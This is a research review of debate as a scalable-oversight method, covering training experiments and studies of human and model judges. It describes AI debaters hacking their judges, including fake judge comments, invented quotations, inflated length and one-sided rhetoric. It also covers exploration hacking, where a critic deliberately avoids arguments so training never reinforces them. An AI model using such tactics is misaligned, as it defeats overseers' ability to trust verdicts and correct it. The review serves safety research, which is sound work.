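A developer who saw only the rewards would think the system had improved a lot. Judge accuracy is still 75%, but a judge who approved everything would get 70%. The MCC falls by half because the judge has lost most of its ability to reject wrong answers.

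### How the verdicts came apart from the truth

Something similar happened under protocol A. The reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and the proposer's accuracy peaked and then declined. The proposer had learned to add comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

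With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The peaks on new questions were:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, protocol A | 72.6% |
| Judge, protocol AB | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between an AI judge's verdicts and the reference answers. The two-point gain is small and is based on four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same question as independent.

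The researchers consider the stability more important in practice, and this seems right. A developer without reference answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so training is likely to continue past that point. But debate also trained more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower learning would also delay reward hacking, so it may explain part of the stability, though it's a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

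Reward hacking also spread easily to new questions. When the reward came from reference answers, the model did much better on its training questions than on new ones, but the difference was much smaller when the reward came from the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge may work on nearly any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. A few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect the system's answers to all questions.

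Two attempts to help the judge without a critic did worse than protocol A. One showed the judge two solutions and asked it to choose the better one. The other made the proposer write short, numbered steps, which resembles the theorists' advice to break an argument into parts that a person can check. With numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly, perhaps because the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics.

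### A critic that tries to fool the judge

The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

Even with a limit, the critic didn't learn to be fair. In most runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding earned no reward. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also objected to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A critic instructed to attack every solution ended up behaving the same way.

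In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they can mostly tolerate this. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case regardless of guilt. They accept a critic that lies as long as the proposer's first answers become more accurate, since a developer will use only those. But they concede that the critic's capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" flaws fall short of the attorney ideal, and that a word limit may keep it from explaining a subtle error.

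A third turn can help a weak judge handle such a critic. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The MCC then held up best under ABA and worst under A. In AB debates, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge believed them. When the proposer could reply, the judge again paid more attention to the mathematics, although the proposer's replies also contained many capital letters and accusations. The weakened judge with three turns produced almost the same proposer accuracy as the normal judge with two. The third turn made no difference for the normal judge.

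When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but the training rewards still brought its accuracy up to about the usual peak. With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing it, yet the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test because they had prompted the bad behaviour rather than trained it into the model.

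### True objections that don't convince

A critic may fail because it can't recognise a wrong answer or because it can't convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested these possibilities by training only the critic, using reference answers to determine its reward. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying the proposer's answer as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict, and its reward rose only slowly.

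So the model could learn which answers were wrong, but had trouble learning to convince the judge. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, and the second task also required the critic to defend correct answers. Kenton and colleagues don't know the cause. The judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or too hard to change.

This is a problem when the evidence is long. Suppose the ministry's critic knows that the warehouse costs 9 million, but the proof is spread over three hundred pages of delivery notes and the critic has only 150 words. An honest summary might win two of the judge's eight votes, while a confident false claim that the table doesn't add up might win three. The critic learns to lie because its reward is 0.375 for the false claim and only 0.25 for the honest summary. The proposer also loses little by hiding errors where the proof is long. A higher word limit would give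 the critic room for the delivery notes, but it would also let critics win by writing more again.

Another difficulty in these experiments is that the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. Even after the critic exposes the faulty step, the judge may have to solve the problem itself, whereas in the theoretical protocols it would only have to check that step.

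### Right answers that the judge rejects

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with open models and school competition problems in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. When the judge was much weaker than the debaters, debate training raised the proposer's accuracy more than consultancy training did, but less than training with rewards based on the correct answers. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, all the methods did about equally well, because this judge was almost always right already.

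The judges' verdicts got worse in the four-turn debates. After the first 50 steps of training, the weak judge was right far less often, mainly because it had begun to reject correct solutions. The stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly and less severely. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and has the last word.

The proposer can improve even when the judge rejects most of its correct solutions. Suppose the judge approves 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still receive four times as much reward on average, and the proposer can learn from that difference because this kind of training depends on how each attempt compares with others at the same question. The same verdicts would be nearly useless to an official deciding whether to approve a report, since she would turn down four out of five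 good ones. If the critic learned to win every time, the judge would reject every solution and the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more effort into the debate instructions than the consultancy instructions. Kenton and colleagues see an important difference in that these debaters, unlike their own, had largely mastered the problems before training began. These debaters may therefore have had less to gain from improving their mathematics than from becoming more persuasive, but Kenton and colleagues have no detailed explanation of why their own judge stayed reliable.

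### Whether the critic needs training

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a single critique from an untrained model helps some judges assess finished answers. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026) examines whether training the critic adds anything. Instead of training, the researchers simulated a stronger debater by sampling up to 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques per solution, then favouring the samples that the judge scored highest for that debater's side. The debaters alone cost about 500 dollars per question.

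On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the drop in accuracy. Selecting the most effective critiques made no significant difference, so most of the benefit came from having any critic. But Arcadia Alignment used only 28 selected questions in the main experiments, so it could have missed a small effect.

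Kenton and colleagues report the opposite from preliminary runs. With a critic that didn't learn, debate did no better than protocol A, and they conclude that training both sides together is essential. The two findings may be compatible. Sampling picks the best solution to each question separately, so the proposer never learns a trick that works on every question. Over a long training run, however, it could learn to get past a critic that never changes.

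Training also requires models that are capable of debating. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, in which the critic assigns probabilities to the proposer's claims. The smallest critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the proposer hardly changed, often producing claims that had little to do with the one it was supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. That may be right, but the protocol depends on breaking a question into sensible parts, and models that can't do this are a poor test of it.

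### Arguments that never come up

Training can reward only what a debater actually tries. Suppose a critic could expose the ministry's report with one unusual argument, but produces that argument only once in 10,000 attempts. If training consists of 5,000 debates, the chance that the argument never appears is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 61%

The proposer then has no reason to avoid the flaw, and the critic's record looks the same as if the argument didn't exist. A 95% chance of seeing the argument even once would require about 30,000 debates.

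| How often the critic tries the argument | Never seen in 5,000 debates | Never seen in 50,000 debates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.5% | 95% |

The 50,000 debates in the second column are roughly as many as in a run by Wells and colleagues, who held 512 debates per training step for about 100 steps. Even that may be too few for a specialised argument. If an argument applies to only one report in a hundred, the critic could use it in only 500 of the 50,000 debates. If the critic tries it in one of every 10,000 debates where it applies, there is a 95% chance that it never appears. An argument also earns no reward unless the judge accepts it. If the judge does so only a quarter of the time, the chance of no reward in the original 5,000 debates rises from 61% to 88%.

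The calculation assumes that the critic's behavior stays the same. But Wells and colleagues point out that training may reward simpler arguments of the same kind first and so make the unusual one more likely, which sampling from an untrained model can't do.

More debates won't help against exploration hacking, in which the critic deliberately avoids the argument so that training never reinforces it. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues therefore requires an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of such a guarantee a major gap.

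They need the guarantee because their case assumes that training ends near a global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other strategy. Rewards that level off don't prove this. Kenton and colleagues matched their debaters against versions from slightly earlier and later in training, and found no consistent improvement after about 40% of the run. The debaters may have found their best strategies by then or just stopped finding new ones.

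Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for getting a guarantee. One is to keep the proposer fixed and continue training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward falls sharply, the critic had missed something. If it doesn't, the result is reassuring only if the extra training would have brought out any missing arguments, and a critic could prevent that by avoiding them on purpose. Another idea is to sample many attempts from a different, trusted model and check how much reward they earn. They also suggest looking inside the network for signs that it is avoiding certain strategies, and strongly expect that a solution will need new methods of this kind.

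### Learning what the judge accepts

Debate theory usually assumes that the debaters know how the judge will respond to each argument. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn this from the verdicts.

In one of their examples, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. The proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments. One argument always leads the judge to the correct verdict. With the other, the judge adopts whichever answer the critic's reply supports. Neither debater knows which argument is which, so the proposer starts with a random combination of answer and argument and keeps that combination until it loses a round.

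One time in four, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the unreliable argument. If the critic's reply supports that answer, the proposer wins and keeps giving it. Over 1,000 rounds, this produces an average of at least 250 wrong answers. If the critic always supports the opposite answer, every combination of answer and argument except the right one loses, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

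A critic that agrees with a false answer is a bad critic, but its worst-case losses don't show this. The proposer might have an unbeatable argument in every round, and then all critics lose equally often. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that the critic could have avoided. They prove that the number of wrong answers is never higher than the proposer's losses plus these avoidable losses. The reward that Kenton and colleagues used would also favour objecting, as long as the critic tries it.

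In another example, even with the better measure, opposed debaters give wrong answers in half of all rounds in the worst case, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training. However, their cooperating debaters share the goal of giving correct answers, and a developer who has only the judge's verdicts can't reward that goal directly. Rewarding both debaters for the judge's approval would bring back the risk that they agree on a lie.

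Wrong verdicts can also lead debaters to make more mistakes than the judge does. In one construction, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average with a reliable judge, however long they continue. If the judge gives an average of 100 wrong verdicts, they make at least 150 mistakes on average, whatever strategy they use. In other cases, wrong verdicts cause mistakes in proportion to the number of wrong verdicts times the number of mistakes the debaters would make with a reliable judge. If they would make ten mistakes with a reliable judge, 100 wrong verdicts can lead to on the order of a thousand. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the share of mistakes can eventually fall to the share of wrong labels.

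These results cast some doubt on the expectation that random errors average out. But the proofs rely on judges that Lechner and colleagues designed to be hard to learn from, so they don't show how much harm occasional errors would do with an ordinary judge.

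## Experiments on why judges are convinced of wrong answers

Suppose the official in the ministry's case has read the invoice for 0.9 million and the supplier's letter correcting it, and the critic has explained what the letter means. She can still accept the report, perhaps because she already believed the programme was affordable or because the proposer sounds like an experienced accountant. Giving the critic more time or a higher word limit wouldn't necessarily help.

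### The same evidence in a more persuasive style

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models argue about who was guilty in four short detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had been most inclined to think guilty. Both debaters knew the whole story and had instructions not to invent facts. Each set the scene, made an accusation and then gave a rebuttal.

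The researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- **Anchoring:** the debater leans on information that the judge met early on.
- **Verbosity:** the speech is longer.
- **Fallacies:** the debater uses faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses technical or legal language that adds nothing.

There were 68 debates in total, made up of the four originals and two versions of each style for each side of each story. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought the culprit was, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

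On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to raise a 50% win rate to about 59%. Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The verbose speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so the verbosity estimate may not reflect length alone.

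Liu and colleagues screened the manipulated debates before showing them to people. Six language models judged each manipulated debate and its original. The researchers kept the manipulated version only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The screening probably made the effect larger, so the 8.6 points don't measure how much typical rhetoric sways people. But training would also select for whatever works on the judge. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which styles to use, but a debater might discover them on its own during training. Kenton and colleagues point out that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task.

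A more serious limitation is that the study left the other side's speeches unchanged from the original debate, so no opponent responded to the manipulation, for instance by naming the fallacy or telling the judge that the jargon meant nothing. The study shows that these styles can sway people who read both sides, but it doesn't test whether a critic could undo the effect. It also doesn't test what happens when both debaters use the same tricks, as they might after training. The effects might then partly cancel out.

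After the verdict, 30% of judges correctly identified the biased side. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the bias may have made them less likely to choose that side, but judges who had already rejected a side may also have been more likely to call it biased.

The order of speaking seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the order was the same in every version of a story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used a model as the judge in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* and found a significant advantage for the second speaker. Researchers can remove such effects by having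 both debaters write at the same time and showing the speeches in both orders, but they then lose the direct reply that made speaking in turn useful in Glazer and Rubinstein's example.

Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence, perhaps with a checklist. This is worth testing, but the people who focused on physical evidence may already have been better at reaching the right verdict.

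### People who begin with the wrong answer

Judges also bring prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues studied this in 2026 with 507 people and ten technologies that many people know little about. Participants first said whether they thought a technology, such as supersonic aircraft, existed. They then chose between two more specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up when it concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to pick the second statement, which is false.

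Each person then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. Among the 92 people who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

In the debate condition, people switched to the right answer more readily than they switched away from it. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 changed to the right one (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it (11%). Some improvement might be expected even from random switching, because the group started below 50%, but random switching would move similar shares in both directions. In consultancy, 16 of 39 moved to the right answer and 18 of 41 moved away from it, so people changed their minds often without getting closer to the truth. Final accuracy differed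 by only nine points between the two formats, which could be chance in groups this small.

The results look less reassuring when split by what people believed about the technology in general:

| Format | General belief | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | correct | 60% | 58% | 58 | 73 |
| Consultancy | false | 38% | 34% | 57 | 74 |
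| Debate | correct | 62% | 70% | 55 | 66 |
| Debate | false | 20% | 44% | 61 | 70 |

Debate more than doubled the accuracy of people with a false general belief, but most of them still chose the wrong statement. They were also slightly more confident afterwards than people who started with a correct belief. In consultancy, confidence rose by about 16 points while accuracy fell.

More confident verdicts were still right more often. Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts of people who judged debates alone with those that others gave before discussing the debates in groups. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85, which made up about a quarter of the total. A developer who accepted only those verdicts would therefore still get a wrong answer 25% of the time. The confidence scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident",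 so 85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of being right.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people hold stronger views. The judges, 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, assessed factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while in consultancy accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

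Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream beliefs and for sceptics. Its lead over consultancy was much larger for the mainstream group (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not significant), because only the mainstream group became less accurate in consultancy. Among judges who started with the right answer and heard a consultant argue for a false one, 60% of the mainstream group gave up the right answer, compared with 39% of sceptics. Generally accepting the scientific consensus did little to protect people from believing a specific false claim that came with citations.

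Judges who were confident in a wrong answer were hard to correct in either format. Among those at least 70% sure, a third changed to the right answer after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate had a clearer benefit for judges who were at least 70% sure of the right answer, who abandoned it 13% of the time after a debate and 27% after a consultancy.

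Rahman and colleagues also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debate (0.231) and worse after consultancy (0.335). They were overconfident in both formats, especially when they were more than 80% confident.

### More research and more conviction

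In both of those studies, the consultant argued for a wrong answer about half the time. An ordinary AI system is usually right, so people who trust it will do quite well, and its occasional errors are harder to catch. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a system that was right on 75% of the questions. Participants knew that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

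In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with an early version of ChatGPT's model. Half first read an argument for each answer, which amounts to a debate without replies. On average, participants raised the probability they gave to the model's answer from 53% to 81%. They ended up 71% accurate, which is lower than if they had accepted the model's answer every time.

Reading both arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy. It made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and they moved less towards the model's answer in general. Similarly, when models judged open debates in the earlier experiment, a second debater helped mostly when the first one was wrong. But the people who read both arguments were also less well calibrated, because those who deferred to the model with high confidence were right three times out of four.

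Some participants caught errors by asking the model the same thing in different ways until it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this would work against a system that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving. In other cases participants were just lucky, because the model happened to give a different, correct answer during the conversation.

The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Half also received questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. For every wrong answer, experts had judged at least one of these questions likely to lead a layperson towards the truth.

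The list didn't help, as people who had it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the system's answer, including when it was wrong. The participants had seen the answer before they started looking, and people who search with an answer in mind will usually find something that seems to support it. An official who reads the report's conclusion before looking through the invoices could make the same mistake.

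In the published version, Recchia and colleagues caution that these results show little about scalable oversight beyond the simple methods they tried. Neither experiment had an opponent answering the system's claims. But the results do suggest checking, in any debate experiment, whether the judge does better than someone who accepts every answer. They also suggest hiding the system's preferred answer from the judge until the debate is over, though this is difficult if the task is to approve a report.

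### Model judges that recognise a conflict and ignore it

Most proposals for training with debate use a model as the judge, because nobody can pay people to read hundreds of thousands of debates. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several models. The table shows accuracy for judges with no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
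| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Two other small models also became less accurate. The larger models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so the debate offered them little new information and could mainly persuade them to abandon correct beliefs. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief.

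They also told some judges to hold a false general belief, to imitate the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4, given such a belief, was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. It's hard to know whether real beliefs would have the same effect, because a judge that refused to change its mind may just have been staying in character. The instructions asked the judges to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to revise it if they met good reasons.

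*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) describes a more direct failure to use visible evidence. Xu asked models to check factual claims without debaters. The judge received all the evidence and could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. The data set labels this evidence as conflicting, but a panel of three models answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96.

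On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four newer models gave a one-sided verdict 21% to 48% of the time, even though the instructions described when to answer "conflicting", said not to reduce such cases to one side, and included three worked examples. With neutral instructions, the rate rose to about 60% or more for all four.

Xu then asked the models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence contained material support for both sides. The two models that passed Xu's checks for this test recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had earlier ignored it. Where they had correctly given a one-sided verdict, they reported a conflict less than 12% of the time. So the judges could often see the counterevidence when asked about it directly, even though it hadn't affected their verdict.

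Common remedies worked only partly. High confidence didn't separate the wrong one-sided verdicts from the right ones well enough to be useful. Making the judge break up the claim before giving a verdict corrected about half of the errors, but for the strongest model much of that gain came from labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting. The fresh question might be a better alarm in a debate. A developer could ask a second copy of the judge whether the transcript contains serious evidence against the verdict, and send the case to a person if the answer is yes. With rates like those in Xu's test, this would catch about two thirds of such errors, but people would also have to review up to one in eight correct verdicts. Nobody has tried this on debates, and no independent annotators have confirmed that the evidence in Xu's test cases conflicts.

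Debate judges are even less able to report a conflict, because they usually have to pick one of two answers. When Xu's judges had no option to answer "conflicting", they gave one-sided verdicts on more than 84% of the conflicting cases. If two invoices in a budget conflict and nobody knows which is valid, a judge who must pick a winner will probably do so anyway.

### Juries and shared mistakes

If one judge is unreliable, it seems natural to ask several. For three independent judges who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

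3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.613, the accuracy in the pooled group of human judges, this gives 66.7%. Carro and colleagues tested the idea by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and counting each group's votes. The majority was right in 62.5% of groups, up from 43.1% before the debate. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, 65.3% of groups were right, up from 45.8%.

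The weighted vote gave the highest human accuracy in the study, but most of the improvement came from the debate, not the voting. A simple majority vote was only about one percentage point more accurate than the individual judges in the pool. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups than the simple majority did, and it had the same two-group lead before the debate. Discussing the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes didn't help either, as accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

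Voting helps less than the formula predicts when judges make the same mistakes. In this invented example, half the debates are easy and half are misleading, and judges vote independently within each kind:

| | Easy debates | Misleading debates | All debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge is right | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority of three is right | 97% | 22% | 59% |
| Majority of seven is right | 99.7% | 13% | 56% |

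The average judge is right more often than not, but larger juries do worse because they are more reliably wrong on misleading debates. Their agreement would also make the wrong answer look more trustworthy. In the COVID-19 debates of Chowdhury and colleagues, judges likewise agreed more but were right less often when the debaters stopped searching for new evidence.

Model judges share many mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single model judged 89.55% of answers correctly, and the best jury of three judged 89.61% correctly. The strongest judges made most of their mistakes on the same answers. Carro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from using seven model judges instead of three.

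Letting copies of one model discuss the case can make things worse. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven judges, gave some a true general belief and some a false one, and let them exchange arguments after the debate. They then counted how often a judge in the minority changed sides:

| Panel | Judges with a true belief gave up the right answer | Judges with a false belief adopted the right answer |
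|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, minorities with the right answer switched to a wrong one more often than minorities with a wrong answer switched to the right one, even though the correct minorities had been more confident on average (81.5 against 78.7 in the panels of three). When the researchers required a panel of three copies to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, mostly because panels that had started with a correct majority gave up the right answer during discussion.

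Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, with discussion raising the accuracy of the seven-judge version from 58% to 64%. The contrast between mixed and uniform panels is clear for seven judges but could be chance for three. The mixed panels also varied two things at once, the judges' models and their invented personalities. Carro and colleagues call these results preliminary. They didn't test voting in mixed panels, which might well be the best combination.

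Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce this danger. If all the jurors shared a bias, adding more jurors would not remove it. They also argue that a jury should judge reliably even on the worst claims a debater could steer it towards. Experiments with fixed statements, such as those of Carro and colleagues, measure only a jury's average performance.

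The difference matters a great deal in training. Suppose each of seven judges accepts 10% of false arguments, independently of the others. A majority will accept about one false argument in 370. A debater that tries thousands of arguments will still find some that work, and training will make it use them more often. If the judges tend to make the same errors, the debater will find such arguments sooner.

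### A protocol for a judge who is sometimes wrong

Theorists have tried to design rules that account for such errors. In 2025, Irving described a protocol for the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly and that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, the critic commits to a rule that marks at most a share ε of all questions as unreliable. If the debate reaches a marked question, the critic can replace the person's answer with any answer it likes.

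This protects against a dishonest proposer that relies on human error. If people wrongly accept a certain kind of invoice, an honest critic can mark questions about those invoices and supply the right answers. But a dishonest critic can also overturn correct answers, so an honest proposer needs an argument that still works whichever answers the critic changes. With unlimited debaters, the proposer can win exactly when it has such an argument.

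Suppose that, in the dispute about 99 papers, whether each paper counts is a single question for a person, these 99 questions are the only ones, and ε is 5%. The critic can then change four answers. If 66 papers support the conclusion, 62 remain and the proposer still wins. If only 52 support it, 48 remain and the proposer loses, although its conclusion was true. The ministry's cost table would also fail here, as it did under the stability rules.

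The critic's rule could be far too long to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of the critic, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a question comes up, the judge asks Cliff whether to mark it, then resets Cliff to its saved state so that it can't adapt its answers to the course of the debate. The judge also asks Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. This works only if Cliff has already worked out its objections to an enormous number of possible questions. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually during the debate, but doesn't know how to do that when different parts of an argument lead to the same question.

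It is harder to say what "a share of all questions" means. If it means the questions people normally answer, there might be 10,000 of them, and 5% would be 500, enough for the critic to mark all 99 papers and win whatever they contained. A commenter on Irving's post similarly objected that the answers relevant to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all possible answers. The assumption about human error doesn't help much either. Even if people are wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, trained debaters could steer almost every dispute into that 1%.

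If it means the questions that actually come up between trained debaters, the developer can at least observe them. But debaters have learned to win on those questions, so human errors may be much more common there. A systematic error can therefore defeat the protocol. For example, if jargon sways the judge, debaters will learn to put disputes in jargon, and the share of wrong answers can rise far above ε while the judge's accuracy on ordinary questions stays the same.

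Another commenter asked how anyone would choose ε without known correct answers. One suggestion was to give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and measure how often they disagree with the usual judges. This works only for errors that extra effort can correct, but Recchia and colleagues' freelancers became more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of extra effort. The other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. That would give the most protection that still allows useful work, which may be less than the judges' errors require.
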